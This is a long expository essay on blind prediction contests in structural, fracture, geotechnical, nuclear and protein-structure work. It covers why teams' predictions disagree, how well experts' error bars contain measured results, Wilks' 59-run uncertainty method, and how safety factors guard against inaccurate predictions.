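In December 2020, researchers in Japan shook a full-scale steel hospital containing medical equipment. According to *2020 Blind Prediction Competition for Integrated Complex Structural and Nonstructural Assessment* (Kurata, Gipson and colleagues, 2022), 81 teams registered and 18 submitted predictions for the structure. The predictions were mostly accurate for the building's overall response, such as the acceleration of the roof, but less accurate for individual parts, such as the rotation at the foot of a column, even though the organisers had supplied results from earlier tests on some of those parts. The paper plots only the best entries, so readers can't tell how far the others were from them.

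A simple method can do as well as an elaborate one. In 2021 PEER ran a contest on a concrete column of the kind common in buildings designed before the 1990s, which drew 116 entries. NC State University's *NC State Ph.D. Students Win Blind Prediction Contest* (2021) reports that a professor and six students spent at most a couple of hours on hand calculations. They predicted that the column would fail suddenly in shear after little sideways movement, and tied with two other teams for first place in the researchers' category. With so many entries, some will come close by luck, but this team correctly identified how the column would fail as well as predicting a number close to the result.

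Most contests score a team once, which makes luck hard to separate from skill. *Uncertainty in the Simulation of Concrete Fracture and Comparison with Blind Competitions*, by Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, is unusual because it lists one group's own errors on eight tests from five contests. The lead authors work for the company that makes the concrete simulation program ATENA. They won a 2015 contest in Toronto, where their strength predictions for two tests on one very large beam were 6% too high and 8.5% too low. In 2021 they used the same program on a very similar beam at Berkeley, and their predictions for its two tests were 25% and 22% too low.

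Much of the Berkeley team's error came from trying to make the model more realistic by allowing for the concrete shrinking as it dried, which cut the predicted strength in the first test by about a quarter. A later run with the program's default settings and no shrinkage was only 12% out. Yet for another beam, made of steel-fibre concrete, the team found afterwards that it needed to include shrinkage to reproduce the early part of the test. Including shrinkage was defensible in both cases, and nobody could have known beforehand whether it would improve the score.

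The size of the error also depends on what counts as the load. The first prediction was almost 50% below the force that the testing machine applied at Berkeley. Adding the beam's own considerable weight to both the prediction and the measurement reduces the error to 25%. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the same prediction.

In 2023 the group entered a contest at TU Delft in the Netherlands on two prestressed beams. It overestimated the strength of one by 8% and of the other by 69%. For the second beam, the group had assumed a perfect bond between the factory-made part and the concrete poured on top, but the real beam failed at that joint. Cervenka and colleagues conclude that the most accurate entries in such contests are usually "pure lucky shots", because organisers seldom test enough specimens to show how much the material varies. This conclusion helps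 excuse the group's own large errors, but the group also applies it to the Toronto contest, which it won.

Averaging teams' predictions can remove much of the error when some are too high and others too low. In *Blind prediction of a cyclic pushover test on a two-storey masonry assemblage*, nine consultants who assess buildings in the Dutch region of Groningen predicted how a brick structure would respond to being pushed back and forth. The average of their predictions was a good estimate of the result, but the individual predictions varied widely, so a homeowner who hired only one of the consultants could have received a poor estimate.

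### Which quantities spread most

The table brings together the contests for which there are comparable details.

| Contest | Entries | Quantity of interest | Predictions compared with the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge column, 2010 | 42 | Peak drift in six motions | Average 6% to 33% too low; relatively large spread |
| Seven-storey building, 2006 | 21, of which 5 excluded | Drift between floors | Median 7% to 35% too low; standard deviation 44% to about 100% of the median |
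| Rocking podium, 2019 | 13 | Distribution of peak movement | Average gap of 0.19 to 0.99, where 0 is perfect |
| Wind turbine, smooth flow | 19 models | Power | 25% to 175% of measured |
| Wind turbine, smooth flow | 19 models | Blade-bending force | 85% to 150% of measured |
| Wind turbine, stalled | 19 models | Power | 30% to 275% of measured |
| Wind turbine, stalled | 19 models | Blade-bending force | 60% to 125% of measured |
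| Apartment fire, 2006 | 7 teams | Growth of the fire | Large scatter; generally poor accuracy |
| Embankment at Ballina, 2016 | 28 | Settlement, sideways movement, water pressure | Settlement better than the other two |
| Steel hospital, 2020 | 18 | Overall and local response | Overall response mostly accurate; local response less so |
| Two-storey masonry, Groningen | 9 | Response to repeated pushing | Good on average; large scatter |

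Forces are often easier to predict than displacements. This is true of well-designed concrete columns because, once their steel starts to yield, they resist with a nearly constant force while they continue to move. Two teams can then agree closely on the force and still disagree widely about the movement. This would explain the result on the bridge bent.

The advantage disappears when a structure fails suddenly, because the force never settles on a long plateau. The 69% error at Delft was an error in force. In Sandia's first problem, all four teams underestimated the peak force, while some got the displacement right. Knowing whether something physically limits a quantity is therefore more useful to an engineer than knowing that it is a force.

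Evidence is mixed on whether failure is harder to predict than ordinary response. Disagreement about the turbine's power grew after stall, and Segura and Sattar's column simulations varied most once the columns had begun to lose strength. But the relative spread for the seven-storey building was widest at the smallest drifts, and the podium teams did better on the stronger earthquakes. A small response can be hard to predict in relative terms because it may depend on details that matter less later, such as the stiffness of concrete before it has cracked much. An error of a few millimetres is also a large percentage of a small movement.

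Late events are harder to predict than early ones when each stage depends on the one before. The sixth motion of the bridge column and the growth of the Dalmarnock fire both fit this pattern. The column is the better evidence, because the average prediction got worse even though the last motion was milder than the one before it. But it got worse because the teams' shared bias grew, which doesn't show that they disagreed more.

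## Why teams disagree and what has narrowed the spread

Teams in a blind challenge all receive the same information, so the differences between their predictions must come from how they use it. The most detailed record of that process comes from Sandia's first public Fracture Challenge, in 2012. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2013) includes the teams' own accounts of how they made their predictions and, in many cases, what they think went wrong.

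Thirteen teams had four months to predict how a stainless steel plate about three millimetres thick would tear. The plate had a blunt notch (A), three small holes near the notch's tip (B, C and D) and a far edge (E). The teams had to predict the crack's route, as well as the force and the opening of the notch when a crack first appeared and when the crack started again from the first hole it reached. In the main laboratory, nine of ten specimens cracked from A to D to C to E, and the tenth cracked from A to C to E. Every team predicted one of these two routes, and nearly all got the first force about right, but overall the predictions varied much more than the test results.

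### From the packet to the form

Engineers have no generally accepted rule for when the metal fails, so an analyst first has to choose one. An engineer at the oilfield company Schlumberger used a recent damage rule that treats shearing and stretching differently. A University of Texas team used a simpler rule, in which a block of metal fails once it has deformed by a certain amount. Both entries were among the most successful, but the Schlumberger entry predicted the route through D and the Texas entry predicted the direct route to C.

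The Schlumberger model could produce either route by itself, so the two rules may not explain this difference. Its main adjustable parameter was a reference strain, a measure of how far the metal can deform before it breaks, and the tension tests suggested a value of about 2.0. The simulated crack went through D at values of 2.0 and 2.1, but straight to C at 2.2 and above. At those higher values, the notch also opened a third further before the first crack, although the forces hardly changed.

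The teams therefore needed good calibration data. The packet contained tests on steel bars pulled in tension and on plates with sharp cracks, but none in shear, although the crack from A to D was mainly a shear failure. The supplied tests were enough to set only two of the three coefficients in the Texas team's failure rule, so the team estimated the third from experience with other materials. It later blamed the lack of shear tests for the weakest part of its prediction, the notch opening at which the second crack started. Another team, whose settings matched the tension tests better than the sharp-crack tests, trusted the tension tests and predicted a first visible crack at an opening of 4.7 millimetres. The measured range was 2.2 to 3.5 millimetres.

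The analyst also has to specify the boundary conditions, meaning how the surroundings hold and load the specimen. Sandia gave the pulling speed, 0.0127 millimetres per second, and little else. One team simulated a pull of 5 metres per second, almost 400,000 times the real speed, because its program advanced in tiny time steps and simulating the slow test would have taken too long. Engineers often speed up simulations this way, but here it sent stress waves back and forth through the simulated plate. A team that used 2 metres per second predicted a force 11% too high and an opening 43% too small at the first crack, and blamed the speed for part of the error.

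The size of the blocks in the simulation also affects the predictions. In a mesh-convergence study, the analyst repeats the calculation with smaller and smaller blocks until the answer stops changing. None of the thirteen teams did this for its predictions. One obstacle was computing time, since the Texas team's simulation had more than two million blocks and typically took about 280 hours of processor time. Another was that in many fracture models, the energy needed to tear the metal depends on the size of the blocks, so making them smaller can keep changing the answer. Some teams tried to avoid this problem by using the same block size for the calibration tests and the challenge plate. When a team from NASA, Cornell and Sandia kept the blocks around the notch the same size and enlarged only those further away, the simulated crack took a different route.

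Even a team with a perfect simulation can give the wrong force if it reports a different event from the one the organisers defined. Sandia defined the start of a crack as the moment when a crack a tenth of a millimetre long was visible on the surface. The real cracks began inside the metal, with an audible pop and a sudden drop in force, and usually reached the surface several seconds later. On average, the force was about 8,270 newtons just as it began to drop and about 6,170 newtons once the crack was clearly visible. A team that correctly predicted the force at the start of the drop would therefore have been about a third too high for the visible crack. The Texas team knowingly gave the force just before its first block failed, because it expected the real crack to grow too fast for the laboratory to follow.

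Finally, teams can misreport their own results. Sandia's own team entered times in seconds where it should have entered notch openings in inches, and gave the peak force instead of the force when the surface crack appeared. Its simulation had put that crack at an opening of 3.10 millimetres and a force of 8,017 newtons. The one specimen in the main laboratory that cracked along the same path began to crack at 3.54 millimetres and 8,066 newtons. The simulation was about 12% too low on the opening and 1% too low on the force, but the submitted values didn't show this.

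A team from two University of California and Illinois campuses confused two measures of stretching. It took its failure threshold, 0.08, from the average stretch of the whole test bar, but its program compared that number with the stretch at the most deformed point. Based on the same tests, the threshold at that point should have been between about 0.25 and 1, so the simulated plate cracked much too early. Boyce and colleagues conclude that mistakes like these "can overwhelm any predictivity" in the models. That conclusion is a judgement, because they do not count the mistakes or measure their total effect, but the two examples make it plausible.

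### Sorting the causes

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) divides the uncertainty in computer predictions into six categories. The table follows Boyce and colleagues' definitions, which apply the categories to fracture, and gives an example of each from the 2012 challenge.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | An input has the wrong value | The Texas team estimated a coefficient from experience with other materials |
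| Model inadequacy | The equations have the wrong form | One team's thin-shell model allowed only straight cracks through the thickness, but the real cracks slanted |
| Residual variability | Nature varies in ways the model leaves out | Nine specimens that took the same route began to crack at openings from 1.98 to 2.78 mm |
| Parametric variability | The analyst lets an input vary because its true value is unknown | Sandia's team tried two values of its tearing parameter, 0.90 and 1.50, to cover the scatter in the tension tests |
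| Observation error | The calibration tests are wrong or do not represent the problem | Teams calibrated on tension tests and then predicted a shear failure |
| Code uncertainty | The numerical method distorts the answer | A coarser mesh away from the notch changed the crack's route |

Entering seconds instead of inches doesn't fit any of these categories, because the scheme assumes that analysts ran the calculation they intended and reported it correctly. That is a large assumption to make about volunteers working to a deadline.

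The categories can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Changing the reference strain or the mesh could switch the crack's route, and another team later found that moving hole D slightly closer to the notch could too. A wrong route in a submission could therefore have at least three causes.

Some of the apparent error was the organisers' fault. In the drawing, the distance from the notch to D was 0.667 times the distance from the notch to C. Boyce and colleagues measured thirteen of the plates and found that this ratio was 0.644 or less in the ten that cracked through D, and 0.653 or more in the three that cracked directly to C. Machining errors of less than a tenth of a millimetre had made most specimens crack through D. A team that predicted the direct route was therefore probably right about the plate as drawn.

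Most of the teams' diagnoses deserve some caution because the teams wrote them after seeing the results, when almost any weakness in a model can look like the reason for its failure. Stronger evidence comes from teams that changed one thing, reran the simulation and got a different answer.

### The same code in different hands

Nuclear engineers can more easily isolate the effect of human choices, because many organisations simulate reactor accidents with the same few computer programs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) describes "user effects" in several of the agency's International Standard Problems, in which different people modelled the same experiment with the same program and got widely varying results, whichever program they used.

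These programs still leave many choices to the user. They represent a plant mostly as a network of one-dimensional sections, and the user decides how to divide the real equipment into them. A reactor vessel is three-dimensional, so there is no single correct way to divide it. *Effect of RELAP5/MOD3.2 user options on calculated results* compares three versions for a small pipe break in Westinghouse's AP600 reactor design. One gives the vessel a nearly three-dimensional layout, another simplifies the channel that carries water down to the core, and the third treats the core as one-dimensional. An experienced analyst might defend any of them, depending on the purpose of the calculation.

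The user also has to choose between physical models, estimate how much heat leaks out, describe the pumps and valves, and set the time step size. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists eight such sources of the user effect, including typing errors. Its review of earlier work concludes that users have a dominant effect on the predicted behaviour. The standard problems showed that a newer generation of codes had not drastically reduced this effect, although engineers had expected it to.

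Analysts may not be responsible for all of this variation. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* (Aksan, D'Auria and Städtke, 1993) finds that differences attributed to the "user effect" can have other causes. For example, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the same code can produce noticeably different results on a different computer or with a different compiler, the software that turns the program into machine instructions. An analyst who installs the code on a new machine could therefore change the answer without making any modelling decision.

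*Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* describes an exercise that isolates the user less well. Six organisations made six calculations of one cooling experiment with five different codes, so it is hard to separate the user's effect from the code's, as in the PANDA steam test. The organisations made their calculations after the test, so the exercise is useful for studying modelling choices but not for measuring blind accuracy.

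The agency recommends mostly organisational remedies, including training, detailed guidelines, a fixed version of the code and an independent engineer to check the input. *The 'Code-User Effect' and the International Training Program* (D'Auria, 2007) describes a course that ended with an examination and gave certificates to those who solved the assigned problems. The agency also suggests requiring every user to follow a single documented method, including the same way of describing the accident and justifying the layout of the model.

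A common method would almost certainly narrow the spread, because it would remove many of the choices that make predictions differ, but it would not necessarily improve the average prediction. The agency notes that experienced users sometimes compensate for a code's known weaknesses by adding engineering knowledge to the input, and a rigid method could prevent this. But the agency also warns that users who tune a model with unrealistic values can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these an analyst has done. Checks on typing, units and drawings would not block useful adjustments, because they only catch mistakes.

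### Fixed data and different analysts

Social scientists and neuroscientists have run a version of this experiment in which any disagreement must come from the analysis. They give many teams the same finished data and the same question, so the teams have no missing measurements to guess and no future test to simulate.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams answered with odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant disadvantage for darker-skinned players.

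The teams used 21 different combinations of additional variables, such as a player's position or league. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs about the answer readily explained the differences in their results. The full range of estimates somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the largest estimate had a very wide margin of error. But the teams still split twenty to nine, which would matter to anyone who had read only one of the analyses.

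Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave brain scans of 108 people to 70 teams. Each team judged whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond when people consider gambles. No two teams processed the scans in exactly the same way. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis. The maximum possible is 50%, an even split.

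The share of teams that said yes varied widely around that average, depending on the hypothesis. About 84% said yes to one hypothesis, and only about 6% said yes to each of three others. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes. The teams' intermediate results, maps of activity across the brain, were often much more alike than their final answers. Teams with similar maps could reach opposite conclusions because they drew the boundary of a region differently or set a different threshold for calling activity significant.

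Similarly, in the Sandia challenge, a small change in one parameter sent the crack to a different hole but barely changed the predicted force. Teams can therefore look further apart than their calculations are if they report only a category, such as the crack's route, and closer together if they report only a quantity that their choices barely affect.

These studies show that teams would still disagree even if they all had the same complete data. They cannot show how much engineering teams would still disagree, because the laws of mechanics rule out many answers that a statistical analysis would allow. Neither study had a measured true answer, such as a load cell reading from a laboratory test, so neither can show whether the majority was right.

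### What changed over repeated rounds

Predictions can converge because teams have learned more about the problem or only because they have adopted a common method. Learning should reduce their errors on a new blind test, whereas a common method alone may bring them no closer to the measurement. The second round of the concrete-wall benchmark could not distinguish between these explanations, because the teams already had the results. Teams can also share a method and still disagree widely, as they did in the PANDA steam test.

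Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2016) report in *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* that the organisers acted on several lessons from 2012, giving fourteen teams the missing shear tests and the measured dimensions of the finished specimens. That removed two known causes of error, but new ones appeared. The organisers had switched to a titanium alloy and asked for predictions at two pulling speeds, one a thousand times the other. In the fast test, the metal broke in about a tenth of a second, too quickly for the heat from its own deformation to escape, so teams now had to decide how to model this heat. They also applied the boundary conditions inconsistently.

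The organisers changed the metal, the shape and the speed along with the packet, so comparing the spreads in the two rounds can't show how much the better packet helped. A cleaner experiment would give the shear data to only half the teams. With just fourteen teams, even that might not produce a clear answer.

Soil engineers have the longest gap between comparable exercises. In the early 1990s, a project called VELACS (Verification of Liquefaction Analyses by Centrifuge Studies) asked teams to predict how wet sand would behave in simulated earthquakes. Experimenters spun small models in a centrifuge, which presses the sand together as strongly as the weight of a much deeper layer would. Arulanandan and Scott edited the proceedings, *Verification of Numerical Procedures for the Analysis of Soil Liquefaction Problems* (1993). The project covered nine kinds of model, including level ground,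 sloping ground and embankments. Predictions varied widely. Laboratories also got different results on some tests that were meant to be identical, which made it hard to tell how much of a team's error came from its simulation.

The later Liquefaction Experiments and Analysis Projects studied a narrower problem much more thoroughly. For the 2017 round, nine centrifuge laboratories ran 24 tests on the same basic model, a gently sloping bed of one standard sand. They deliberately varied the density of the sand and the strength of shaking, so the organisers could estimate how far the slope should move under each combination and separate the effect of those differences from the remaining scatter between laboratories.

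The organisers also split the prediction into stages. Teams first received laboratory tests on small samples of the sand and showed how well their models reproduced them. They then received the recorded shaking for the centrifuge tests and predicted the response without seeing it. If a team couldn't reproduce the laboratory tests, there was a problem with its model of the sand or its parameters, regardless of how well it predicted the centrifuge tests. The organisers of the 2012 Sandia challenge couldn't check this because each team submitted only the final result of a long calculation.

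*LEAP-2017* (Manzari, El Ghoraiby and colleagues, 2020) compares eleven sets of these blind simulations with the tests. Several reproduced the observed trends, but the teams found it hard to match acceleration, water pressure and ground movement all at once. These results sound better than those of VELACS, probably in part because modelling has improved. But the newer teams also had an easier shape to model, more data on the sand and more consistent experiments. The most certain improvement is in the measurements the organisers used to judge the predictions.

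A blind problem works only once, so engineers can't easily find out whether they have improved by having today's teams predict the old VELACS tests. The results have been public since the 1990s, and modellers have used them for years to develop and check their methods.

### Protein structures

Biologists avoid this difficulty by setting dozens of new problems in every round of the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take laboratories months or years to work out. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out or soon will, and publish only the order of the amino acids. Teams submit predicted shapes before the measured ones become public.

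The main score is the global distance test. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts how many amino acids are close to their correct positions:

Score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. A perfect prediction scores 100. Using four distances gives a prediction some credit for a roughly correct shape and more for a precise one.

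For many years, predictions improved slowly for proteins that did not resemble any with a known structure. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, an AI system trained on known protein structures, and its median score across all targets was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. These were blind predictions of new structures, so tuning to the answers can't explain the gain.

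At first, the improvement widened the gap between the best method and the rest, because AlphaFold 2 was so far ahead of the other entries in 2020. DeepMind published the code the following year. It did not enter the 2022 round, but most of the leading teams built on its system. Sharing a method made their predictions more likely to agree, so their agreement was much weaker evidence of accuracy than their scores on the new proteins.

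Blind contests alone probably wouldn't produce a similar leap in fracture or earthquake engineering. CASP gave researchers a trustworthy way to tell which methods worked, but DeepMind also needed a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures, all recorded in a standard form, to train a system that worked so well. The Sandia teams had a few tests on one batch of steel, and their next challenge used a different metal.

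## Error bars and safety margins

A wrong prediction does less harm if the engineer who made it knows how wrong it might be. An engineer who expects a beam to carry 100 tonnes, give or take 50, will load it more cautiously than if the margin were 5. Stated bounds are meant to show how far off a prediction might be, and the organisers of a blind challenge can test them by counting how many contain the measured result.

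### Seven experts and an embankment

In 1974 a team from MIT piled extra soil onto an embankment north of Boston until it failed. Seven acknowledged experts had predicted how much extra fill this would take, and Hynes and Vanmarcke published a comparison of the predictions with the result in 1976. According to *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007), each expert gave a best estimate and an interval that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer.

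The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of added fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, about 17% too low. Christian considers that a good estimate because failure depends on the embankment's total height, and the added fill was only part of it. But none of the seven intervals contained 18.7 feet.

If each interval had had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, the probability of seven misses would have been (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. That figure overstates the evidence. The experts had all studied the same data on the same clay, so anything unusual about the ground could have misled them all at once, which makes their predictions for this one embankment closer to a single test than to seven.

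The experts also gave a minimum and a maximum, and only three of these ranges contained the result. Several were about as wide as the expert's own 50% interval, or narrower, which makes no sense if the expert meant both literally. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that words like "minimum" mean very little unless the expert attaches a probability to them.

Twenty-six audience members also made estimates, with much less time to prepare, and sixteen of their 50% intervals contained the result. Christian says it is unclear why they did better than the experts. Part of the reason may be that their best estimates fell about evenly on either side of the true value, while the experts' average was three feet too low. An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. The experts' intervals should still have allowed for the possibility that the usual methods are all wrong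 in the same direction.

In *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (1992), Winkler, Hora and Baca reviewed many such studies for the US nuclear regulator. In the text they call the embankment intervals 95% intervals, which would make the result far worse, but in their table they treat them as 50% intervals, as Christian does. The table below compares the embankment with some of their other cases.

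| Who gave the intervals | Number of intervals | Should contain the true value | Did contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment experts | 7 | 50% | 0% |
| Embankment audience | 26 | 50% | 62% |
| Physicists, one series of measured constants | 27 | 50% | 41% |
| Space scientists, reliability of space systems | 80 | 90% | 56% |
| Weather forecasters, minimum and maximum temperatures | 432 | 50% | 54% |
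| Weather forecasters, temperature and rain up to five days ahead | 1,269 | 50% | 27% |

Experts usually give intervals that are too narrow, but they can learn not to. In Chicago, forecasters gave 17,514 probabilities of rain or snow, and it rained or snowed almost exactly as often as they said it would. Winkler and colleagues point out that these forecasters repeat the same task, have good data, soon find out whether they were right and are rewarded for doing well. The last row of the table suggests that this skill doesn't carry over automatically to a less familiar task. The question format probably mattered as well, because the researchers asked the forecasters in that row for the probabilities of fixed ranges, which also produced worse results in the temperature study.

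Feedback helps beginners too. In one study of business students, the share of 50% intervals that contained the true answer rose from 34% to 44% after the students saw how they had done on their first ten questions. Another study found that people judged their own accuracy better after listing reasons their answer might be wrong. Engineers who design embankments get little feedback of this kind. Most embankments never fail, so engineers seldom learn how much more fill one could have taken.

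### Bounds in the fracture challenges

The organisers of the 2012 Sandia challenge invited the thirteen teams to give lower and upper bounds with their predictions, but didn't say how to set them. Boyce and colleagues report that some teams gave a single number without bounds, while others gave bounds wider than the considerable scatter in the tests.

Wide bounds were not necessarily a mistake. Test variability covers only differences between specimens, so a team that also doubts its failure rule should give bounds wider than that. A design engineer might find such bounds frustrating, but with narrower ones the team would have overstated what it knew.

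Most teams that gave bounds set them by varying a few material parameters that the calibration data had left uncertain. A team from Dallas and Cincinnati used a model in which tiny holes grow inside the metal and join up. It ran the simulation with two values, 0.004 and 0.008, for the fraction of the volume that holes must fill before they start to join. Both values came from simulations of the tension tests. Averaging the two runs gave a predicted notch opening of 4.7 millimetres, well above anything the laboratory measured. The team later concluded that the tension tests had led it to underestimate how fast the holes form and grow. Its bounds couldn't reflect this error because it had used the same tests to set them.

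The University of Texas team's lower bound for the first crack covered a different kind of uncertainty. The team had reported the moment just before its first block failed, and it used the organisers' definition of a visible crack only for its lower bound. The gap between the two reflected uncertainty about which event the laboratory would be able to record, much more than uncertainty about whether the team had modelled the steel correctly. Two teams' bounds could therefore be equally wide but reflect different sources of uncertainty.

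Nearly every team left out some variation that it could have included. Teams usually fitted their models to the average behaviour of the steel and ignored the scatter between samples. None systematically varied the positions of the holes within the machining tolerances, although small errors in those positions determined the crack's path.

In the second challenge, in 2014, the organisers supplied data on how much the material and the dimensions varied, but few teams put bounds on their predictions, according to *The Sandia Fracture Challenge: How Ductile Failure Predictions Fair* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2018). The third, in 2016, used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal cavities, and the organisers explicitly asked the teams how much the results would vary. The teams set their bounds in "vastly different" ways, and the measured stretching of the surface tended to vary more than they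 had predicted. Surprisingly few considered the pores that printing leaves in the metal, despite having detailed scans of them. There was no standard way to put bounds on a measured curve, so the organisers had no agreed way to score the teams' bounds against it.

Boyce and colleagues think the inconsistency in 2012 came mainly from lack of time, since the participants were volunteers. They also note that engineers have little guidance on how to set bounds, or on how many calibration tests they need to learn how much a material varies.

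### Fifty-nine runs of one code

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for estimating the uncertainty in a prediction. Suppose a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. The regulator wants to know how hot the metal tubes around the fuel will get, which in the United States must not exceed 1,204°C. The analyst lists the uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's power, the rate at which water escapes and how well steam carries heat away, and gives each one a range and a probability distribution. The analyst then draws a random value for every input, runs the simulation code, records the peak temperature and repeats this with new values.

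The number of runs comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s. The analyst wants a temperature that at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Call the true 95% point L. Nobody knows L, but by definition each random run has a 95% chance of falling below it. The chance that all n runs fall below it is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reaches L or higher is

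1 − 0.95ⁿ

If at least one run reaches L, then the hottest run does. To be 95% confident of this, the analyst needs

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This means 0.95ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is 58.4. With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. The analyst therefore runs the code 59 times and reports the hottest result. An interval with both a lower and an upper limit takes 93 runs.

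The formula is popular because 59 runs are enough whether there are five uncertain inputs or fifty, and however the results are distributed. But 59 runs can still be too many for a slow simulation. Each run of the Texas team's fracture simulation took 280 processor-hours, or about 40 hours even if its seven processors shared the work perfectly. At that rate, 59 runs would have used up more than three of the challenge's four months.

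However, the 95% refers to runs of the code, not to real accidents. If the code leaves out some process and always calculates a peak 100°C too low, the hottest of the 59 runs will also be 100°C too low. Running the code 10,000 times would locate L much more precisely, but L would still be 100°C too low. The formula also takes the input ranges as given. If the analyst makes them too narrow, as the embankment experts made their intervals, the range of results will be too narrow as well.

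A range can be too narrow even when it is based on measured data. Christian gives an example in which he drew six values for the speed of a shear wave through soil from a random number generator with an average of 240 metres per second and a standard deviation of 24. The six values averaged 223, with a standard deviation of about 14. The draw was somewhat unlucky, but an engineer with only those six numbers could not have known that. A range based on them would have been too narrow and centred too low.

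An analyst's choice of model can affect an estimate more than all the inputs together. Winkler and colleagues describe a European exercise from the 1980s in which eight teams estimated how likely a reactor's backup water supply was to fail. Each team drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. At first, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. The ratio rose to 36 after the teams compared their reasoning but still used their own trees. It fell to 9 when they used the same tree with different data, and to almost 1 when they shared the data too. If one team had calculated an uncertainty interval by varying only the failure rates in its own tree, the interval would have left out the teams' disagreement about the tree.

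The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tested the 59-run approach in its BEMUSE programme during the 2000s. About ten teams, most of them using Wilks's formula, put uncertainty bands around their simulations of a test in which a small experimental reactor in Idaho lost its coolant. The bands mostly contained the measured temperatures, but some were much wider than others, largely because the teams had chosen different uncertain inputs and given them different ranges. The good coverage is weak evidence for the approach, because the test dated from 1982 and its results had been available for years.

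A harder follow-up test, PREMIUM, dealt with the reflooding of overheated fuel. Teams used measurements from a German rig, FEBA, to set uncertainty ranges for the relevant parts of their codes, then applied those ranges to a French rig, PERICLES, without seeing its results. The resulting error bands generally contained the FEBA measurements, but several failed to contain those from PERICLES. Teams also derived very different input ranges from the same data, even when they used the same code, so the user effect applies to error bars as well as predictions. Both rigs reproduced the same stage of the same accident, and a real reactor differs from either rig much more than the rigs differ from each other.

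GEMIX, the fluid-dynamics benchmark with uncertainty bands, raised the same problem in a simpler setting. Two streams of water flowed side by side into a channel and mixed. A team could easily vary the speed and density of the incoming water, but it also had to decide whether to treat its turbulence model as uncertain. In the PANDA gas-layer benchmark, small changes to the turbulence model had altered one team's results significantly. Bands that cover only the incoming flow would miss this effect. Because the GEMIX teams could choose their own methods, a narrow band might mean that a team's simulation was better or only that the team had counted fewer sources of uncertainty.

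### Building safely despite disagreement

Experts can disagree by a factor of two about when a bridge or pressure vessel would fail. Such failures are still rare, mainly because engineers don't rely on the predictions being accurate.

The simplest protection is a safety factor, which is the strength of a structure divided by the load it has to carry. Christian also sets out the theory behind it. If R is the strength and Q the load, the margin of safety is M = R − Q, and the structure fails when M drops below zero. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is

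σ_M = √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

Dividing the average margin by σ_M gives the reliability index, β, the number of standard deviations between the expected margin and failure.

A beam with an average strength of 150 kilonewtons and an average load of 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. If the standard deviations are 20 for strength and 15 for load, σ_M is 25 and β is 50/25, or 2. For normally distributed values, the chance of failure is then about 2%. If both standard deviations double, β falls to 1 and the chance of failure rises to 16%, although the safety factor is still 1.5. A bias shared by every model can increase the chance of failure just as much without showing up in the calculation. If every model overestimates the strength and the true average is 125, β is 1 with the original standard deviations, but the engineer will still calculate 2.

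The blind contests suggest roughly how large a safety factor engineers would have needed. Dividing the ATENA group's worst Delft prediction, which was 69% too high, by 1.5 would still have allowed a load 13% above what the beam could carry. The same group's predictions for the Berkeley beam were more than 20% too low, which would have wasted concrete without making the beam unsafe. The embankment experts also erred on the safe side. A builder who stopped at their average prediction of 15.6 feet would have had about three feet to spare.

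In practice, most safety factors come from building codes and long experience rather than a new calculation of β for each design. That experience is valuable because it includes failures, after which engineers can raise the factor or change the rules. A new kind of structure has no such record, so an old factor might be too small for it.

Conservative assumptions, such as weak material, heavy loads or bad conditions, protect in a similar way. Traditional US rules for reactor accidents, for instance, require analysts to assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. Christian objects that this approach is usually expensive and sometimes impossible, and that someone eventually has to decide how conservative is enough.

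A safety margin also works only if the engineer knows which kind of failure to guard against. The steel in the San Diego bridge column was about a quarter stronger than specified. A column whose steel is stronger in bending can pass larger sideways forces to the foundation and to its own concrete, and concrete can fail suddenly under such forces. Assuming a low steel strength is therefore conservative for bending but may underestimate the risk of shear failure.

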